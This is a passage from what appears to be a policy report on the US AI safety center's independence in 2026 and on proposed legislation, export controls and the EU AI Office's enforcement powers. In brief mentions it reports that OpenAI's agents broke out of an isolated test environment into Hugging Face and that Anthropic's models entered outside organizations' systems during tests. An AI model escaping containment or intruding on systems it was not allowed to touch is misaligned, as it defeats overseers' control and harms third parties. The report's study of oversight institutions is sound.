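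The legal basis was weak in places. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that a transaction needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered almost all foreigners. It also treated giving a foreigner access to a model as releasing technology to that person. The department had previously used "release" only for cases in which someone obtains the technology itself, such as source code. A person who types a question into Claude receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters.

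The department might reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this argument fits poorly with the existing rules. They exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the same restriction, although a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. A company had already challenged the controls in court on 23 June.

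The government loosened the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added further safeguards.

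Accounts differ on the center's role in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department and named the center. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require such a review.

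Transformer found that the center had only a peripheral role. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the result had little effect on a contest among people close to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that one of them, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that another, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

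Both accounts could be true, because a test can show what a model can do without settling how the government should respond. But Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 was returning makes it harder to believe that the center's findings drove the decision. Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the center thought well of the safeguards in place when the government acted.

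That is a company's paraphrase of a test of its own product, and it is all the public was given. Strong safeguards would also not have answered every concern, since the second letter discussed the risk that the models could be diverted to the wrong users. The center could have cleared up the matter by publishing its results, but at least three days before the first letter, officials had told it to stop publishing results.

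### What the center stopped publishing

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Khanna later wrote that the White House had ousted him, but the evidence for that is weaker than in Burns's case. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

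On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why officials had blocked the center from publishing model assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The pause was only partial, and Khanna's letter also quoted an assessment that the center had published in July.

The center released at least two evaluations after the June instruction, both of Chinese models. It finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and posted the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The center judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

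In the second evaluation, which Khanna quoted, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one week after its release. The two institutes had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. They also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of its target, while the leading American models did so in about 20 cases on average. The text names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but gives only a group average for the American models.

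Khanna's main complaint, based on press reports, was that the center's latest evaluations left out findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the center to study this and publish the results where appropriate. The center's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September included such findings, but the key findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain nothing on the subject. The omission is odd, because the administration had asked for these findings and they embarrassed a rival. Khanna requested an answer by 1 September.

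The center also continued to work on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

| Type of publication | After the June instruction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of American frontier models | Officials ordered a pause | Gizmodo, Transformer |
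| Abilities and safeguards of Chinese models | Two evaluations in July | CAISI, UK AISI / CAISI |
| Propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Missing from the July findings | House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats |
| Tests developed with a company | Scale published one in October | FedScoop |
| Guidance on how to test | Draft in November | NIST |

The first loss matters most, because American companies make the most capable models. In late 2024 the center and the UK institute jointly published their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By the summer of 2026, readers had to look in the developers' own documents to learn what government testers had found in a new American model. Transformer observed that the documents from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and from Anthropic for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US center.

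Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But the Kimi K3 assessment covered this subject and gave scores without instructions, so the center could have reported on American models in the same way. Budd's request that the center publish "to the extent possible" would have allowed officials to withhold dangerous details.

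### The move toward the White House

In August the administration finished the voluntary testing framework that the executive order had called for but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a new body to coordinate AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). That month he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his chief official for AI.

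On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

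The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former government officials, who asked not to be named, said the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Both stories describe a change in the same direction, but the first describes a transfer of three people, while the second describes an informal arrangement that could leave everyone's official post unchanged.

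An informal arrangement is harder for outsiders to check than a formal one. If the president moved the center by a published order, Congress could see who was responsible for it and question that person. As long as the center still officially reports to NIST, Raman is accountable for work that other people may be directing.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and mute its findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had similarly argued in June, in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), that the administration's openness to outside interests and its cuts to agencies undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI's risks. Events in the spring and summer partly support these concerns. White House officials reportedly removed a director over his former employer and decided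 which reports the public could read, but there is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result.

The center has some support in the industry. In June, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen it. A developer can benefit from a credible government test, especially if the alternative is an export control imposed without warning.

Others see the move as an opportunity, telling the Associated Press that being near the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The export-control episode is the best argument for their side. The center had technical staff and had recently tested the model, but people elsewhere made the decision. If the center's director had been present, he might at least have told them what the tests had found. In Britain, the prime minister acted on a warning from the UK institute within a day.

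The hope of more money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget and no increase had followed by November. The hope of more influence is reasonable, but the center could gain influence without the White House controlling what it publishes. The UK institute is also close to the head of government and still publishes regularly. So far, the American center has come under closer control and published less, with little public sign of greater influence.

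### The six questions applied to the US center

1. Who appoints and dismisses the director? Formally the Commerce Department does, but the White House reportedly forced out Burns. No law gives the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal. On 8 November the center still had no permanent head, more than three months after the department had promised one within weeks.

2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? Congress still does, one year at a time, and the regular sum is still $10 million. Transformer puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology. This explains why the article gives the UK institute almost six times as much money while the Associated Press makes it eight times. The first figure includes the loan and the second leaves it out.

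3. Who decides what the center tests? Its scientists design the tests, and political officials set many of the subjects. The AI Action Plan told them to examine Chinese propaganda, and Executive Order 14409 gave the official measurement of cyber capabilities to other agencies.

4. Who approves publication? In June 2026 White House officials did, although the center is part of NIST. In May the Commerce Department had also taken down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

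5. Who can abolish or move the center? The commerce secretary could close it or merge it with another part of NIST, and the president could order him to. Congress could make that harder by attaching conditions to the money. Moving the center's duties out of the department altogether would raise more difficult legal questions, because the underlying powers belong to NIST.

6. What entitles it to see a model? Only an agreement with the developer. The June order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for releasing models, but consent has looked less voluntary since the export controls. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path that the order laid out. Those tools belong to the export control bureau, and the center cannot use them to demand a model or to insist that anyone act on what it finds.

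## Proposals to write the US center into law

A commerce secretary created the US center, and a later secretary could close it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to write the center into law, as South Korea has already done for its institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) got the furthest. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 in the last week of June, about two weeks after officials told the center to stop publishing reviews of American models.

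### The terms of H.R. 9363

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 18 June. His four co-sponsors included the House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee. The committee then replaced the whole text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

Under the substitute, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would have 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the center's fourth name, though its initials would go back to CAISI. The secretary would have three months to appoint a director, whose duties would include evaluating American and foreign AI systems and setting up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers. The tests could be classified and could cover cyberattacks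 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center would have no power to make or enforce rules. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. These provisions would all expire five years after becoming law.

The substitute made some substantial changes, although the House Science Committee's record of the meeting says it made only "conforming and technical changes". The original House text required the director to publish the center's standards, guidelines and best practices, and the substitute dropped that requirement. NIST's laboratories would probably publish standards anyway, but the center itself would have to publish only a definition of the AI systems it covers. The substitute also gave the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA a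 part in writing that definition.

The committee adopted three amendments to the substitute by voice vote, on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and the assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. None changes the center's relationship with the secretary or the White House.

### Why an authorization is not money

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorizing act normally sets up a program and states how much Congress may spend on it, but the program gets money only when Congress passes an appropriation, usually every year. Congress can appropriate less than the authorized sum, or nothing. It can also fund something it has never specifically authorized, as it does with the center.

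H.R. 9363 would double the center's regular $10 million only if Congress approved the money each year. The center would have to compete for it within a much larger spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for a group of agencies that includes the Justice Department and NASA. The center's $20 million would be about 0.025 percent of that.

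Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and another to remove the limit on technical experts, but withdrew both. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Transformer's sources gave a more procedural reason, which is that a House rule prevents a bill from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, set at $20 million for the center. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew an amendment on repaying loans, which matters because a loan has partly funded the center.

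### The bill against the events of 2026

H.R. 9363 would have prevented little of what happened to the center in 2026. It sets no fixed term for the director and no limit on dismissal. American courts have long treated the power to appoint an official as including the power to dismiss, unless a statute provides otherwise, so the secretary could still have removed Collin Burns after four days. The bill also sets a deadline only for appointing the first director, so a later vacancy could last indefinitely.

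Congress could require the secretary to explain a dismissal to its committees in advance. Federal law already requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. That requirement did not stop Trump from removing more than a dozen inspectors general without notice in January 2025. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. Still, a notice rule would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to leave Burns's removal almost unexplained.

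The bill would make some difference to publication. Under it, the director "may" release an evaluation as he or she "determines appropriate". Because this gives the choice specifically to the director, one who wanted to publish in June could have argued that White House officials had no right to decide for him. But he would have been arguing with people who could get him dismissed, and a director who preferred to obey would have broken no law. A better clause would make publication the default, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets.

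The substitute also requires the center's publications to go through NIST's internal review, to the extent the director finds practicable. Scientific review can catch mistakes and give a report more authority, but it can also delay an unwelcome one. A determined director could use the practicability exception to limit the delay.

The center would also need a company's consent to publish any information the company had given it, and that information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The text is unclear about whether this covers test results. A developer could argue that a score reveals something about a model it lent to the center in confidence, while the center could reply that it produced the score itself. This is rarely a problem with Chinese open-weight models, because the center can test them without the developer's help. The rule could therefore reinforce the pattern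 of 2026, when the center reported on Chinese models but not on American ones.

The same clause might have mattered more in the dispute over export controls. If a company gave the center information, the clause would stop any government, including the federal one, from using it to regulate the company's related activities. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, had told Congress that assessing Anthropic's models was the center's job. If the center's assessment used information from Anthropic, the company could have argued that H.R. 9363 made the controls unlawful. The department could have answered that it had other evidence, or that it was regulating exports and not the activity Anthropic had disclosed.

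The clause makes sense because companies will tell a tester more if their answers cannot be used against them. But it could also stop the government from acting on the center's most serious finding, and the bill makes no exception for emergencies.

The bill would also let the director join any interagency discussion of AI policy convened by the president's office, and send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. Had these provisions been in force, the center would have had a stronger claim to take part in planning the June executive order. They would have given it less influence over the export controls, because the president's advisers could still have met informally without the director, who would have had no vote even when present.

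The bill would mainly protect the center from closure. It would place the center "in" NIST, so until the law expired, no president could formally move it to the White House or abolish it without another act of Congress. Transformer argues that this stability would help insulate the center from politics and attract talent. But the bill would not stop the center's officials from reporting informally to the White House, as former officials said they were doing in November. It also would not have stopped the Commerce Department from deleting its web page about testing agreements, because it does not require the center to disclose those agreements.

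### A center that licenses auditors

H.R. 9363 began as part of a much larger plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, two days after Trump's executive order. A discussion draft is a bill that nobody has yet formally introduced, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains.

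The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. It would also let the center charge fees to large developers and auditors and spend the income without an appropriation from Congress. This income would protect the center from a hostile budget committee better than a higher authorization could. But it would make the center partly dependent on money from the companies it tests, although the fees could not exceed its costs and the center would have to set them through a public rulemaking.

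The center would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one, give it access to internal records and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The center would receive the reports and could order extra audits or refer violations to the attorney general. Transformer notes that developers would not have to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

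The draft is stronger on publication than H.R. 9363 in one respect, because it would require the director to publish periodic reports on audit findings, after removing trade secrets and anything that threatened national security or public safety. The reports would give the findings only in aggregate, so a reader might learn that several developers had weak safeguards but not which ones. The draft has the same rule on company consent as H.R. 9363.

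The plan would also have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models, and most Democrats thought this provision was too broad. Transformer reported in July that their objection had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and that its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

H.R. 9363 was one of those parts. Another was the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July and which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would move the licensing of auditors from the center to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would also write the rules. The commerce secretary would choose this official without a Senate vote, so the new regulator would face less outside scrutiny on appointment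 than the under secretary who runs NIST, who needs Senate confirmation even though NIST doesn't regulate anyone.

Separating testing from regulation could help the center keep the trust that NIST enjoys as a neutral tester, which it might lose if it licensed auditors and referred developers for prosecution. But the center would still have no formal influence over what happens after a test. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the under secretary oversees the auditors, the commerce secretary issues emergency orders, and the center is not mentioned.

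The emergency orders are directly relevant to the events of June. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

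If this had been law in June, the administration would have found it harder to act against Anthropic by private letter if its reason was the danger of a catastrophe. But it could have cited another reason, such as the risk that the models would reach foreign military users, and continued to rely on export controls.

### The Senate bill on standards

*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) describes a milder approach. Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced their bill on 26 February, before any of the year's disputes over the center. The bill would authorize the center within NIST and have it write voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations with companies and federal agencies. This would put into law the kind of cooperation the center set up its consortium for in 2024.

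The bill would also create testbeds, shared facilities for testing AI systems, with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The sponsors present the center mainly as a way to help American companies innovate, and they mention no protection for its director or findings in their announcement. In April Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed another version in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill that opens with a section on the center. Members of both parties evidently want a law for the center, but they disagree about how much it should do.

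### Whether the center should leave NIST or Commerce

H.R. 9363 would allow the commerce secretary to study whether the center should move to another agency in the department or become an agency of its own. Transformer describes the bill as calling for a study, but the text makes the study optional.

Some lawmakers have privately discussed going further and moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. Their main argument is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War has expertise in military uses of AI, and State has expertise in diplomacy.

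A move to the Department of War would probably make it harder for the center to publish, since much of its work is secret. It could also put off companies, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Department of Energy looks like the best of the three, because its laboratories already do both open and classified science. The Great American AI Act draft proposes the smallest change, moving the center out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce. That would give the center more standing in the department, and its director would report directly to the secretary instead of through the NIST director.

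The debate gives too much weight to the choice of department. White House officials reportedly forced out Burns and halted publication, and they have similar authority over Energy, War and State. A new host could bring the center more money or better computers, but would not protect it from the president's staff unless Congress also limited what they could do.

### What happens in January 2027

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

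| Proposal | Where it would put the center | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Inside NIST | House committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act draft | In Commerce, outside NIST | Sponsors had not introduced it as of July |
| FRONTIER Act | Creates a separate under secretary | House referred it to two committees in July |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Inside NIST | Sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate in February |

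The full House did not vote on H.R. 9363 soon after the committee's unanimous vote. In August, Modern Action, a website that explains legislation, still listed the committee's decision as the bill's latest action. The FRONTIER Act had not yet had a committee vote. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action after the July referral. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

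Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. A sponsor can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again, even if the committee approved it before. This has already happened to several of the science committee's AI bills. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* lists the LIFT AI Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act among those the committee approved in 2024. The committee considered both again in June 2026, at the same meeting as H.R. 9363.

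H.R. 9363 could still pass in the last weeks of the session as part of a larger bill that Congress is keen to finish. The law it would amend, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed this way. Congress included it in that year's defense bill, which became law on 1 January 2021, two days before the session ended.

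## European Union: an office with powers of enforcement

While the US Congress was still debating a law for its center, the European Union's AI Office began using much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand developers' documents, test their models, require changes and pursue fines. But the Office has no legal personality. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which is also responsible for helping Europe's AI industry grow.

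### A function of the Commission

The European Commission set up the Office on its own authority, before the EU's AI Act became law. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) puts the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. The Office must follow that department's yearly management plan and the Commission's internal procedures.

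The AI Act did not make the AI Office any more separate from the Commission. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. A company that wants to contest a fine therefore has to sue the Commission, and the commissioners are jointly responsible for what the Office's staff do in their name.

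The Office counts as an AI safety institute because of its technical work. Under the 2024 decision, it must develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks and carry out evaluations. It has a team for AI safety, and it represents the EU in the international network of institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it also has regulatory power.

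### From a request for documents to a fine

The act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological or nuclear incidents and loss of control. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

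Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce these rules and tells it to entrust the work to the Office. An investigation would normally start with documents. Under Article 91 the Commission can require a provider to supply the records it has to keep and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

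If the documents are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a breach. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives, but does not need the board's agreement. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

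Under Article 93, the Commission can respond to a worrying result by asking a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine, so in practice they are orders. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a recall, which is far more drastic, though a court would probably still require a recall to be proportionate under general EU law. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

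The last step is a fine under Article 101. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, that would be €1.5 billion.

Article 2(8) seriously limits these powers because it excludes research, testing and development from the act until a model goes on the market. The Office can force a company to give it access to a model that Europeans already use, but for pre-deployment testing it appears to depend on the company's consent, as the UK institute does.

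### New powers over chatbots and other systems

The EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments gave the Office new powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. It is now the sole enforcer for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, because OpenAI builds it on its own model and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

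In several respects these powers go further than those over models.

| Power or duty | Models (Articles 88 to 94) | Systems (Articles 75 to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a company's premises | Not mentioned | Yes, with a judge's authorization where national law requires it |
| Order a company to keep data and documents | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties for delay | Not mentioned | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |
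| Publish decisions | Not mentioned | Required for binding commitments and findings of a breach |

For now, the Office can use its new powers mainly to enforce transparency rules and bans on certain practices. The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

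### What the Office has done since August 2026

So far the Commission appears to have used only the mildest of its powers over models, which is to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. According to a Spanish article, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. The article describes one set of questions on safety and another on copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the Commission sent the requests on 1 September, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and is better placed to know.

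The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request under Article 75a, which covers AI systems. But TIC's en la Web gives Article 91 as the basis for these letters, and requests under that article are not voluntary. A developer that declined to answer because of the title could therefore make an expensive mistake.

The Commission spoke more sternly after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

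A month later Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the two incidents because the Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

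Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an attack on another organization's live systems qualifies. But the act seems to use that phrase for trials that a company plans in writing beforehand, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. The Commission has a better argument if its questions concern the safeguards for models already on sale, because the exemption would not protect those.

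Some European politicians think the Commission has been too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI intrusion from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, an ordered measure or a fine under the rules for models.

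### How many people do the work

The Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. A Commission official told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that 38 of them worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The 38 is the closest thing to a count of technical staff, but the official did not say how many were scientists or engineers. Politis puts the two teams' combined total at 71, and Uuk cites a New York Times estimate of about 40 people in the safety unit.

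Other sources give lower figures. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, a count that probably leaves out one of the two teams. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article that puts the enforcement team at 36, reports that eight think tanks had asked for 160 people by 2030.

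The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes these people as already joining, but Soares reports that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with them, the safety team would be small for checking dozens of developers, designing tests and following incidents in several countries. Requesting documents takes less staff time than running evaluations, so a staff shortage may partly explain why the Commission began with letters.

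### Promoter, regulator and target of pressure

The 2024 decision requires the Office to investigate AI companies, but also to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. Its new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, will likewise support innovation and adoption as well as testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

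These jobs do not always conflict. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so strict enforcement against them need not hurt a European company. The jobs would conflict more if the Office found a serious problem in a model from Mistral AI, the French developer, or in a foreign model that many European firms depended on.

On paper, the Commission is well protected from national governments, because the EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. But governments still have influence, since they consult with the Office through the AI Board and their representatives vote on the detailed rules for evaluations. They can also press for stronger enforcement. Hungary, for example, has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

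It is hard to separate the practical reasons for delaying the high-risk rules from the political ones. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The New York Times article that Uuk summarizes attributes it to fears about competitiveness. Both probably played a part. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on the date the act set in 2024. Fixing the date in legislation protected those powers, because the Commission could not have postponed it alone.

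Pressure from Washington is more direct. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules, but the New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. There is no public evidence that American pressure has stopped a particular investigation. The concern is that the people who would approve a recall also have to consider trade with the US, and outsiders might never learn whether trade had decided the matter.

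Companies have a subtler influence. Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces the act partly using developers' own definitions of safety. A developer decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to disclose that it made these decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare without telling them what to choose. The classification would help the Office ask better questions, but the Office would still need its own tests to find out whether a company's choices were good.

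### The scientific panel and its alerts

Outside experts have the strongest protections for independence in the system. The act created a 60-member scientific panel to advise the Office. The Commission selects members for their expertise in AI and their independence from AI providers, and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. Under Article 68, members may not take instructions from anyone, a protection the Office's own staff lack, and must publish a declaration of their interests. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began.

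The panel's main power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. It can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. For example, if several members found that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the panel would send its evidence to the Office. The Commission would inform the AI Board and could then request documents, evaluate the model and ask the provider to restrict it. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its own work.

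The Commission "may" take these steps after an alert, but Article 90 does not oblige it to. The article sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Commission to give reasons or publish the alert. By contrast, under the 2026 amendments, if a national authority asks the Office to look into an AI system, the Office has four months to say whether it will act or explain why not. Parliament and the member states could give the panel the same right with a short amendment.

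The panel's members also have a duty of confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the evidence if the Commission ignored an alert based on a company's private data. An alert puts a warning on record and informs member states of it once the Commission decides to pursue it, but the Commission can choose to take no further action.

### The argument over a separate agency

Parliament's 2023 negotiating position called for the Office to be an independent EU body with legal personality. Negotiators settled on something less than an agency, inside the Commission but with its own budget line, according to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog summary of a Euractiv report. The Office's autonomy was still a sensitive subject within the Commission in January 2024. The decision the Commission adopted that month drew on existing staff and spending programs.

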